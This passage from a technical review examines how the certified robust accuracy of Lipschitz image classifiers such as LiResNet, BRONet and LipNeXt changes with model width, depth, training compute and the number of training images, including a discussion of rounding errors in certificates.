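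Widening the network still improved certified accuracy at the largest size tried. On CIFAR-10, three successive doublings of the channels added 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 points, though each doubling quadruples the weights in a block. Adding depth was more parameter-efficient than adding width over this range. The 30-block network matched the widest network's certified accuracy with about 60% as many weights in its blocks.

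Extra depth raised clean and certified accuracy by almost the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at about 14 points. The larger networks certified about the same share of their correctly classified images as the smaller ones did.

On ImageNet, Hu, Zou and colleagues trained only one size of network, so their result does not show how accuracy changes with size. The network had 86 million parameters and reached 45.6% clean and 35.0% certified accuracy after 400 epochs on eight A100s. This was the first ImageNet result with a deterministic certificate.

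### Dense layers at the end of the network

Hu, Leino and colleagues added dense layers to the 12 × 512 LiResNet, just before the final classification layer, because they wanted a better place for extra parameters than another convolutional block. Every output of a dense layer depends on every input, so the layer has many weights, but it takes little computation. Eight such layers with 2,048 units each add about 34 million weights.

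Their baseline already trained on generated as well as real images, and certified 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the network | CIFAR-10 certified | CIFAR-100 certified |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| 8 dense layers added | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| 16 dense layers added | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| 8 dense layers, with orthogonal weights in the layers before them | 74.5% | 44.9% |
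| The same, with the 8 added layers also orthogonal and residual | 75.6% | 46.5% |

The first eight layers added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, but the next eight added only 0.3. Making the existing layers orthogonal was more worthwhile than adding layers. Adding capacity through operations that mix information from all positions in the image gained at most 0.3 points.

The completed design, CHORD LiResNet (also known as LiResNet++), reached 87.0% clean and 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a better set of generated images. The original LiResNet reached 82.1% clean accuracy, but Hu, Leino and colleagues did not report clean accuracy for each step, so the separate effect of the dense layers on it is unknown.

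An epoch took 32.4 seconds on an A100 machine, or about seven hours for 800 epochs. Two other ways of making the dense layers orthogonal were slower. One took 37.8 seconds per epoch and had a certified accuracy about a percentage point lower, while the other took 51.2 seconds and reached the same accuracy.

### What a fixed training budget can buy

A larger network takes longer to process each image, so training all networks for the same number of epochs gives the larger ones more compute. Prach and colleagues fixed the training time instead. They tested seven layer types in four sizes, doubling the width each time, and trained each network for 2, 10 and 24 hours on one A100. For each combination, they first tried 16 settings of the learning rate and weight decay in two-hour runs. They used no generated images.

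The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 after 24 hours. The last column shows the size with the highest certified accuracy after two hours, according to the study's technical appendix (2024).

| Layer type | 1.6 million parameters | 6.3 million | 25 million | 100 million | Best size after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.7 / 59.1 | 73.6 / 60.8 | 73.4 / 61.0 | 73.7 / 61.5 | 6.3 million |
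| BCOP | 71.7 / 58.5 | 73.1 / 59.3 | 74.0 / 60.5 | 74.6 / 61.5 | 25 million |
| CPL | 74.9 / 62.5 | 76.1 / 64.2 | 76.6 / 65.1 | 76.8 / 65.2 | 25 million |
| Cayley | 73.1 / 59.5 | 74.2 / 61.1 | 74.4 / 61.0 | 73.6 / 60.1 | 6.3 million |
| LOT | 75.5 / 63.4 | 76.6 / 64.6 | 72.0 / 58.7 | out of memory | 1.6 million |
| SLL | 73.7 / 61.0 | 74.2 / 62.0 | 75.3 / 62.8 | 74.3 / 62.3 | 6.3 million |
| SOC | 74.1 / 61.3 | 75.0 / 62.9 | 76.9 / 66.3 | 76.9 / 65.4 | 25 million |

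Prach and colleagues conclude that the 25-million-parameter size usually does best. This is only partly true on CIFAR-10, where three of the seven layer types did best at 100 million parameters, the largest size. No layer type did best at that size on CIFAR-100.

The best network size grew with the available training time for five of the seven layer types that Prach and colleagues tested. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar pattern in adversarial training, where more compute favours larger models. But Prach and colleagues trained their networks repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, so the extra time added no new data.

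Short training time explains some of the apparent limits on size. The 25-million-parameter LOT network completed only 11 epochs in two hours, compared with 222 for the smallest LOT network, which helps explain its poor result. Between 10 and 24 hours of training, the 100-million-parameter SOC network gained 4.6 points while the 25-million-parameter one gained 0.3, so the larger network might have overtaken it with more time. Choosing settings in two-hour runs may also have worsened the large networks' results.

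The CPL results are better evidence of a real plateau. The largest CPL network could train for more than 2,000 epochs in 24 hours, yet its certified accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than that of the network a quarter of its size. Both did better than the 236-million-parameter CPL network in the earlier comparison, which had a certified accuracy of 64.4%.

Prach and colleagues suggest that the layer types differ mainly in how easily they can pass their input through unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC can act like skip connections, and they generally did better than BCOP and Cayley, which don't act this way or start training close to it. On this view, passing the input through unchanged preserves the differences between images, and therefore the margins that certificates need.

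### Width, depth and rank in BRONet

Lai and colleagues designed BRONet to make orthogonal layers cheaper. Each BRO layer has a weight matrix of the form

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a matrix with m rows and n columns. The layer reverses the n directions spanned by V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it is exactly orthogonal. With a smaller n, called the rank, the layer needs fewer parameters and less computation.

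The two CIFAR versions, BRONet-M and BRONet-L, have the same width and depth. They differ mainly in rank and in how they make their dense layers orthogonal. With Lai and colleagues' new loss, going from 37 to 68 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 69.7% to 70.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 40.1% to 40.2% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100.

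A separate test on CIFAR-100 varied rank and width in a shallower BRONet. With 512 channels, raising the rank from m/8 to 3m/4 gave V six times as many parameters and increased the time per epoch from 1.57 to 3.75 minutes. Certified accuracy fell from 40.2% to 39.8%, although clean accuracy rose from 52.8% to 53.5%. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 channels, with the rank held at m/8, improved both clean accuracy, from 51.6% to 52.8%, and certified accuracy, from 39.2% to 40.2%. Time per epoch rose from 0.66 to 1.57 minutes.

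In their fullest sweep, they trained LipConvNets with BRO layers for 200 epochs. LipConvNet is a lighter architecture common in work on orthogonal layers. The results below are clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Layers | Initial width 32 | Initial width 48 | Initial width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.0 / 35.1 | 49.6 / 35.8 | 50.0 / 36.2 |
| 10 | 48.6 / 35.4 | 49.4 / 36.2 | 49.7 / 36.7 |
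| 15 | 48.6 / 35.5 | 49.4 / 36.5 | 49.9 / 36.6 |
| 20 | 48.6 / 35.7 | 49.3 / 36.1 | 49.6 / 36.5 |

All twelve certified accuracies are within 1.7 points of one another. Doubling the width added 0.8 to 1.3 points but made the 10-layer network take 3.7 times as long to train. Adding layers helped less, and at the greatest width, certified accuracy stopped improving at 10 layers and extra layers did not improve clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 20-layer networks did worse than the 10-layer ones at every width.

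For ImageNet, Lai and colleagues also trained only one model size. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% clean and 37.6% certified accuracy after 400 epochs on eight H100 GPUs. LiResNet, with 98 million parameters, reached 47.3% clean and 35.3% certified accuracy.

### Do these networks underfit?

Hu, Leino and colleagues think Lipschitz networks stop improving because they underfit, meaning they cannot fit even their training images well. They note that LiResNet's gains shrank beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, even though it still lacked the capacity to overfit CIFAR-10. They hypothesize that looseness in the layer bounds compounds with depth. Training has to keep the product of the bounds small, so it constrains a deep network's layers more than necessary.

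The gains from dense layers fit this explanation. Large dense layers easily cause overfitting in ordinary networks, but here they raised certified accuracy on test images. This evidence is indirect because underfitting would show up in training accuracy, and the tables contain only test accuracy.

Other results from the same group complicate the claim. With generated images, the new dense layers raised certified accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. With real images alone, the completed network reached 69.2% and 39.0%, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for the original LiResNet, gains of 2.3 and 0.7 points. If the original networks had badly underfitted the 50,000 real images, extra capacity should have helped more when training on those images alone. The comparison is rough because the two papers trained for different maximum radii, but it suggests that a shortage of data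 also limited the networks.

Underfitting is not universal either. Hu, Zou and colleagues found Tiny-ImageNet easy to overfit, so they added stronger image augmentation. Lai and colleagues lowered BRONet's rank on the same dataset to reduce overfitting.

Lai and colleagues argue theoretically that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity. They bound a network's complexity, a measure of how well it could fit random labels, by its Lipschitz constant times the average length of the input images as vectors, divided by a target margin. They show that low complexity makes large margins on the training set impossible. However, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its length is typically well above 10, while the loss in their proof never exceeds 1. At ordinary margins, the bound is therefore too loose to show that complexity is low. Their measurements are more persuasive, because no training image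 had a margin above 2.0 even when they increased the reward for large margins.

*1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) independently supports this, reporting that fitting the training data generally seems to be a bigger challenge for these networks than generalising from it. Prach and colleagues' technical appendix gives a possible reason: the training loss falls only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, so training to convergence is usually impractical. A network with enough parameters could therefore still underfit because it trains slowly, and making it larger would slow each epoch further. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who also describe earlier models as underfitting, changed both the architecture and how the orthogonal weights are trained, then trained networks with more than a billion parameters.

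## LipNeXt: a Lipschitz network from 64 million to 2 billion parameters

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026 and trained it at sizes from 64 million to 2 billion parameters. The largest version has about 25 times as many parameters as BRONet's ImageNet model. At similar sizes, LipNeXt is only moderately better than earlier designs. Trained without generated images, the 64-million-parameter version certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radius 36/255, compared with 70.6% for a BRONet with 68 million parameters, and their clean accuracy is almost identical. The lead is larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where LipNeXt certifies 32.0% and BRONet 29.0%. The design matters mainly because it makes much larger networks practical to train, which allowed what appears to be the first size sweep of a Lipschitz network up to a billion parameters.

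### What makes the size affordable

Most earlier orthogonal layers store unconstrained numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them. As Brau and colleagues explain, this conversion happens in every forward pass during training, and the gradient must pass back through it. The conversion can also use a lot of memory. When Lai and colleagues compared layer types within one architecture, memory limits allowed only two main LOT layers and six Cayley layers, compared with twelve BRO layers.

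LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrices themselves and updates them in a way that keeps them orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step would leave it. The optimiser therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the surface. From this it builds a matrix A whose transpose is −A, and multiplies the current weights X by the exponential of A:

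X_new = X · exp(A)

The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle.

Computing an exact matrix exponential at every update would take too long. However, large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is usually small and a few terms are enough:

exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

The optimiser uses this version when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05. It adds terms up to A⁴ when this value is between 0.05 and 1, and computes the exact exponential when it is 1 or more. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications per update, regardless of batch size.

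In one update that rotates by 0.03 radians, the approximation stretches vectors by only about one part in ten million. These errors can build up over many thousands of updates, so at the end of each epoch the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. To steady training, it also regularly moves the matrices halfway back to where they were a few updates earlier. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the end-of-epoch replacement, and to 72.4% without the moves back.

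This optimiser works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt's blocks contain no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every image position by an orthogonal matrix R. It then moves one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and the same share down, left and right, leaving the rest in place. It multiplies the result by the transpose of R and by a second orthogonal matrix, M, then replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values. The shifts need no parameters or arithmetic. They also preserve distances exactly, because values that leave one edge of the image re-enter at the opposite edge. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 53.6%.

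To justify the shifts, Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. This holds for kernels that are small compared with the image, but the proof has a gap, and the statement fails for kernels as wide as the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve every distance. The certificates are unaffected because they depend only on the simpler fact that shifts preserve distances.

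The third saving comes from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits. LiResNet's calculations occasionally overflowed in this format, so Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit. BRONet's convolutions need complex numbers, so it can't make full use of low-precision hardware. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one ImageNet epoch takes 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with one billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for the BRONet with 86 million.

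The parameter count is easy to check. Nearly all the parameters are in the two W × W matrices of each block, where W is the number of channels, or width. With 32 blocks and a width of 4,096, this gives

32 × 2 × 4096² ≈ 1.07 billion

The same formula gives 67 and 268 million parameters for the networks that Hu and colleagues label 64 and 256 million, apparently because they count a million as 2^20 (1,048,576).

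It also allows a rough estimate of training compute. If LipNeXt kept LiResNet's grid of 16 × 16 image positions and its 400 epochs on ImageNet, training the largest model would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or five days on one eight-GPU machine. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest adversarial training run used a similar amount of compute, 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

### Certified accuracy against width

Running the sweeps on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute, so Hu and colleagues used 400 randomly chosen classes of the 1,000, or roughly half a million training images, with an ℓ2 radius of 1. In the first sweep, every network had 32 blocks and only the width changed, with each step doubling the number of parameters.

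| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Own gap | Certified ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 67 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 17.6 points | 0.565 |
| 1,456 | 136 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 19.0 points | 0.563 |
| 2,048 | 268 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 19.6 points | 0.572 |
| 2,896 | 537 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 20.3 points | 0.581 |
| 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 21.7 points | 0.580 |

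Over successive doublings of the parameter count, certified accuracy rose by 1.6, 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 points, an average of about 1.8, and clean accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points. Both rose close to linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and every certified result was within 0.2 points of the line. The number of training images stayed the same, so if the number of epochs did too, each doubling in size also roughly doubled the training compute.

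The gap between clean and certified accuracy widened by about one point per doubling of model size, but the share of correctly classified images that the network could certify rose slightly. Each additional point of clean accuracy came with about 0.63 points of certified accuracy. The gap grew because this is less than one, and the share rose because it is more than the initial ratio of certified to clean accuracy, 0.565. On this dataset, making the network larger also brought its certified accuracy closer to the clean accuracy of standard networks.

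The gains in this sweep were nearly equal at each step and showed no sign of slowing. In Bartoldson and colleagues' law for adversarial training, the part of the loss due to limited model size shrinks by about 15% with each doubling, so each gain is about 15% smaller than the last. If LipNeXt had followed that pattern, its total rise of 7.1 points would have come in steps of about 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.4 points.

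However, equal gains in certified accuracy are only weak evidence against a ceiling. Even the largest network certified fewer than a third of the images. If many of the remaining images had margins just below the 1.41 required at radius 1, certified accuracy could keep rising steadily while the loss improved more and more slowly. Hu and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results do not show whether this happened.

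### Depth, and the best shape for a billion parameters

Two further sweeps used the same 400 classes and radius. One kept the width at 2,048 and varied the number of blocks. The other made deeper networks narrower to keep the total at 1.07 billion parameters. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Blocks | Parameters at width 2,048 | Accuracy at width 2,048 | Width for 1.07 billion parameters | Accuracy with 1.07 billion parameters |
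|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67 million | 30.7 / 22.4 | 8,192 | 49.5 / 28.6 |
| 16 | 134 million | 43.5 / 24.7 | 5,792 | 50.4 / 29.2 |
| 32 | 268 million | 45.8 / 26.2 | 4,096 | 51.7 / 30.0 |
| 64 | 537 million | 47.0 / 26.9 | 2,896 | 51.2 / 29.6 |
| 128 | 1.07 billion | 47.5 / 26.8 | 2,048 | 50.1 / 28.9 |

At width 2,048, successive doublings of depth up to 64 blocks raised certified accuracy by 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points. The last row lists the 128-block network twice, with results that differ by 2.1 points of certified accuracy and 2.6 points of clean accuracy, and Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Going from 64 to 128 blocks lowered certified accuracy by 0.1 points if the lower result is right and raised it by 2.0 points if the higher one is, so it is unclear whether depth stops helping at 64 blocks.

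Beyond 32 blocks, adding width was a better use of parameters than adding depth. With 537 million parameters, the wider network certified 28.2% and the deeper one 26.9%. With 1.07 billion, the wider network certified 30.0% and the deeper one either 26.8% or 28.9%, depending on which reported result is correct. But in the much smaller LiResNet networks, depth had been the more efficient way to add parameters.

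The conflicting results differ by more than the average gain from doubling the parameters in the width sweep, and training settings or chance may account for the difference. Such factors probably had less effect on the five results in the width sweep, since they lie so close to a line, but Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would confirm this.

The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight blocks also looks wrong. It is almost 13 points below that for 16 blocks, although certified accuracy differs by only 2.3 points. Shallow depth does not seem to be the cause, because the eight-block network with 1.07 billion parameters has an ordinary ratio of certified to clean accuracy. The figure may be a misprint for 40.7%, which would fit the rest of the column.

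With the total fixed at 1.07 billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the highest certified accuracy, but networks with 8 to 128 blocks all came within 1.4 points of one another. The number of parameters therefore mattered more than the number of blocks they were divided into. The largest network in the width sweep already had the best depth tested for its size, which supports the sweep's results.

### From one to two billion parameters on full ImageNet

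Hu and colleagues trained models of two sizes on all 1,000 classes, with a separate model of each size for each radius because a network has to learn larger margins to certify radius 1. The table again gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Trained for radius 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
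| BRONet with 2 million generated images | 86 million | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt, width 4,096 | 1.07 billion | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, width 5,792 | 2.15 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

On 1,000 classes, doubling the model from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. Both gains are smaller than the 1.8 points per doubling on 400 classes. The gains may have been starting to shrink, or they may be smaller because the task is harder. The same one-billion-parameter design reached 30.0% certified accuracy with 400 classes and only 21.1% with 1,000. Relative to the starting accuracy, the gain at radius 1 was 6%, the same as in the last step of the 400-class sweep. Two sizes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

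Growth in clean accuracy slowed more clearly. At radius 1, clean accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, less than certified accuracy did, so the gap between them narrowed from 19.1 to 18.6 points. At 36/255, the gap widened slightly, from 15.6 to 15.8 points. The gap therefore does not always widen as Lipschitz networks grow, although it did in the 400-class sweep.

Hu and colleagues highlight an 8-point improvement over earlier work at radius 1. The earlier result is 14.2%, from a LiResNet model with a clean accuracy of only 18.8%. Researchers had given this radius little attention for Lipschitz networks, and the two designs differ in more than size. LiResNet is also usually trained for margins up to twice the test radius, compared with 1.5 times for LipNeXt on ImageNet. Training for larger margins tends to lower clean accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the training schedule.

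LipNeXt's lead is much smaller at 36/255. With two million generated images, BRONet certifies 40.7% of test images, slightly more than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 0.5 points less than the largest one. The extra data brought a small network's certified accuracy close to that of a network 25 times its size, though LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still 4.7 points higher.

Changing the loss can also raise certified accuracy as much as doubling the model's size. When Lai and colleagues replaced only the loss used to train LiResNet on ImageNet, its certified accuracy rose 1.3 points, from 35.3% to 36.6%. At the same radius, LipNeXt gained 0.9 points by going from one to two billion parameters. LipNeXt uses LiResNet's older loss, so a newer one might improve its accuracy without adding parameters.

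### Small datasets without generated images

On smaller datasets, the benefit of a larger model depends on the radius. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt at two sizes on three datasets, using only real images.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
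| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

At 36/255, the larger network did better on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it gained 2.0 points for a fourfold increase in size, or 1.0 point per doubling. LiResNet, which was much smaller to begin with, gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points for each doubling of the weights in its blocks when researchers widened it on the same dataset.

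At the other two radii, the larger network did worse on CIFAR-10, by 0.4 points at 72/255 and 2.6 points at 108/255. It reached the margin of 0.200 needed for a certificate at 36/255 on more images, but reached the 0.599 needed at 108/255 on fewer. Whether size improves certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on the radius. Extra capacity might still help at 108/255 if the network were trained for a larger radius.

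This effect is weaker or absent on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the gains shrank as the radius grew, from 2.8 to 1.4 and then 0.4 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, they were 3.0, 4.1 and 2.8 points. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as either CIFAR dataset, which may be part of the reason.

Hu and colleagues report that enlarging the network further kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones, and they blame the overfitting on the small dataset. Adding generated images allowed a network with 512 million parameters to reach 81.7% on CIFAR-10. With the 50,000 real images alone, certified accuracy seems to peak at a few hundred million parameters.

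The paper's claim of "non-saturating gains" with increasing model size is too broad. The width sweep supports it on ImageNet, up to a billion parameters. The depth sweep is ambiguous because the two results conflict, and on CIFAR-10 the gains reversed.

The number of parameters per training image could explain the difference. On CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt had about 1,300 parameters per image and the larger one about 5,400. The largest network in the 400-class sweep had about 2,100, and the largest on full ImageNet had about 1,700. Both were well below the ratio at which certified accuracy had begun to fall at the larger radii on CIFAR-10. The comparison is crude because ImageNet photographs contain more detail and belong to more classes, but the gains on ImageNet might also end if the network grew and the dataset did not.

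### Rounding errors and replication

LipNeXt's certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Brau and colleagues point out that because LipNeXt uses reduced precision, its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training. For example, if each of the 64 large matrices stretched its input by 0.1% too much, the whole network could stretch its input by up to 6.6% too much, and the true certified radii would be about 6% smaller.

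*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* cites LipNeXt as the example of certification at a billion parameters but tests only much smaller, fully connected networks. For normally trained networks running in 32-bit, it reports false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. In 16-bit float16, they occur at radii up to about 0.009, or 6% of 36/255. A search around ordinary test images at the usual radii found no false certificates in the normally trained 32-bit networks, but found some in networks whose weights were deliberately altered to magnify rounding errors. Rounding is therefore unlikely to change published accuracies much if the network runs in 32-bit and its weights have not been altered in this way.

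Proving that rounding is harmless becomes harder as networks grow. The same study built a certifier that allows for rounding errors and tested it on a physics dataset. This allowance lowered the share of inputs certified by 0.42 percentage points at a network width of 128 and by 5.93 points at a width of 1,024. Measuring the actual errors with a 64-bit run reduced the drop to at most 1.4 points.

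The method works only if the number of inputs to each layer, multiplied by the number format's relative rounding error, is well below 1. At LipNeXt's width of 4,096, this product is about 0.0002 for 32-bit numbers but 16 for bfloat16, so the method could not certify a LipNeXt that ran entirely in bfloat16. Many chips add up 16-bit products at higher precision, which reduces the error, but the method does not yet account for this. Hu and colleagues mention bfloat16 only for training, and running the finished network in 32-bit would avoid much of the problem.

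No independent replication of LipNeXt and no larger Lipschitz network seems to have been published by early December 2026. Neither appears in Brau and colleagues' October review of the field. So the slope of 1.8 points per doubling comes from five networks trained by one team. Retraining the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 would be a useful first check, because it would show which of the two published results is right and whether added depth stops helping.

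## Certified accuracy against the number of real training images

On the 50,000 real images of CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt slightly raised certified accuracy at the smallest radius but lowered it at larger ones, which its designers attributed to the small dataset. Prach and Lampert had already tested the effect of dataset size by training 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size on smaller and smaller subsets of standard datasets. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255. They concluded that current networks are limited more by data than by capacity, which contradicts the view that larger models stopped improving because of underfitting.

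### Subsets at a fixed amount of compute

Each subset was a quarter the size of the one before. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the sizes were 50,000, 12,500, 3,125, 781, 195 and 48 images. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they ranged from 60,000 to 58.

A network that trains on fewer images for the same number of epochs also gets less training. To separate the two effects, Prach and Lampert multiplied the number of epochs by the factor by which they had divided the data. Their 1-Lipschitz networks usually trained for 3,000 epochs, which is 150 million images on all of CIFAR-10, counting repeats. A network with 48 images therefore processes each one about 3.1 million times. Doubling the dataset in this design replaces half of the repeats with new images and leaves the compute unchanged.

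They ran the sweep with two very different 1-Lipschitz networks, a convolutional network with CPL layers and an eight-layer fully connected network with AOL layers. They tuned only the peak learning rate, using runs of 100 epochs. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary convolutional network and a version of it for randomized smoothing.

### Five points per doubling

When trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the convolutional 1-Lipschitz network certified about 62% of test images at radius 36/255. The smallest subset, 48 images, is roughly the full set halved ten times, so a slope of 5 points per doubling implies certified accuracy of about 12%, barely above the 10% that a network would score by always giving the same answer.

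On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy stayed almost flat across the smallest subsets, where the networks did little better than chance, and then climbed to roughly 30%. On MNIST, it was already high with few images and flattened as it approached 100%. Prach and Lampert interpret these results and those on CIFAR-10 as parts of one S-shaped curve, in which certified accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the dataset size only in the middle. They fitted no formula to the curve, and no single dataset shows all of it. The CIFAR-10 results lie mostly on the straight part, so they do not show where the upper bend begins.

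The convolutional and fully connected networks performed about equally well on all three datasets when trained for long enough. In ordinary image classification, convolution has a large advantage because it builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. Prach and Lampert conclude that this assumption does not help much in robust classification.

They also call the amount of training data the main factor in robust performance, which holds for a fixed network and training method but not across designs. With the same 50,000 real images, LiResNet reached 66.9%, BRONet 70.6% and LipNeXt 73.2%. LipNeXt beats the networks in the subset sweep by about 11 points, as much as they gain from two doublings of the data.

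Their own smoothing results support this objection. In *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, Prach (2025) notes that the smoothed classifier scored higher than the 1-Lipschitz networks on the same images. The images therefore seem to allow higher certified accuracy than those networks achieve. However, the smoothing figures are estimates from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, not certificates.

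### An earlier sweep with smaller gains

In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a convolutional 1-Lipschitz network with 1.6 million parameters on between 2% and 100% of CIFAR-10. They repeated the sweep with six settings of the loss temperature, τ, which multiplies the network's scores before the loss is computed. When τ is high, even small margins give a low loss, so training mainly improves accuracy. Lowering τ forces the network to widen its margins. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255.

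| Training images | τ = 0.5 | τ = 2 | τ = 8 | Best of the six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.9% | 29.7% | 25.4% | 31.3% |
| 2,500 | 36.3% | 34.4% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| 5,000 | 38.2% | 38.6% | 26.2% | 39.8% |
| 12,500 | 39.2% | 41.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| 25,000 | 40.0% | 43.9% | 28.6% | 43.9% |
| 50,000 | 39.8% | 44.6% | 30.8% | 44.6% |

With the best temperature at each size, certified accuracy rose by an average of 2.4 points per doubling, less than half of what Prach and Lampert found. The gains shrank, and the last doubling added only 0.6 points. At the larger radius of 108/255, the best result was 30.4% with all the data and 30.9% with half of it.

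These networks were probably limited by their training as well as by their data. Béthune and colleagues trained for 300 epochs at every dataset size and used no augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips). Their best result on the full dataset was about 17 points below Prach and Lampert's. Because the number of epochs was fixed, the larger subsets also got more compute, which probably made the curve steeper. The gain of five points per doubling therefore depends on whether the network and training run can make use of the extra images, as well as on CIFAR-10 itself.

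The choice of loss also affects how much certified accuracy improves with more data. Going from 1,000 to 50,000 images added 14.9 points at temperature τ = 2 but only 5.4 at τ = 8. The best temperature was 0.5 or 1 for the four smaller subsets and 2 for the two larger ones, so a sweep that keeps the loss fixed may understate the accuracy achievable at some dataset sizes.

### Why equal gains per doubling

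Prach and Lampert say that they do not know why certified accuracy rises with the logarithm of the dataset size, but they offer two intuitions. In the first, the answer for a test image depends on only a few training images, such as its nearest neighbours. The chance that the nth training image becomes one of those few is then proportional to 1/n. Adding up these chances as the dataset grows from n₁ to n₂ images gives approximately

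1/(n₁ + 1) + … + 1/n₂ ≈ ln(n₂/n₁)

This sum is the same for every doubling, so if each useful image helps equally, each doubling adds the same amount.

The second intuition uses the distance r from a test image to the nearest training image, which should shrink as

r ∝ n^(−1/d*)

where d* is the number of dimensions in which the images effectively vary. Prach and Lampert measured these distances on CIFAR-10 and estimated d* at about 28, far below the 3,072 values in an image. Doubling the dataset then shortens the distance by only about 2.4%. Over the range they measured, this decline is close to a straight line against the logarithm of n. If certified accuracy improves steadily as the nearest training image gets closer, it should follow the same kind of line.

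The estimate also implies that a method relying only on neighbours would improve slowly, since bringing the typical nearest neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take more than 10³¹ images. Networks learn patterns that apply well beyond the nearest images, so the estimate does not predict how they will improve. But under the logarithmic trend, each further gain of the same size still needs twice as much data as the last. Brau and colleagues conclude from this trend that researchers probably cannot keep scaling up data indefinitely.

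### More passes over the same images

In a separate sweep, Prach and Lampert trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied only the length of training, from 24 to 30,000 epochs. Compute increased 1,250-fold, slightly more than the 1,042-fold increase in data from the smallest subset to the full dataset.

Certified accuracy rose with longer training, but each doubling added less than the one before. All the results for both 1-Lipschitz networks lay between 40% and 65%, so longer training added at most 25 points. In the data sweep, increasing the number of real images by a similar factor added about 50 points without any additional compute. Repeated passes therefore cannot substitute for new images. The slow gains in Debenedetti and colleagues' adversarial training runs also support this conclusion.

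The sweep covers only one way of using more compute, because it kept the network size fixed. Prach and Lampert expect longer training to be more useful with more data, and they recommend scaling up both together. Doubling the dataset while keeping the number of epochs the same also doubles the compute, so it might add slightly more than 5 points.

### Robust fitting and the dispute over capacity

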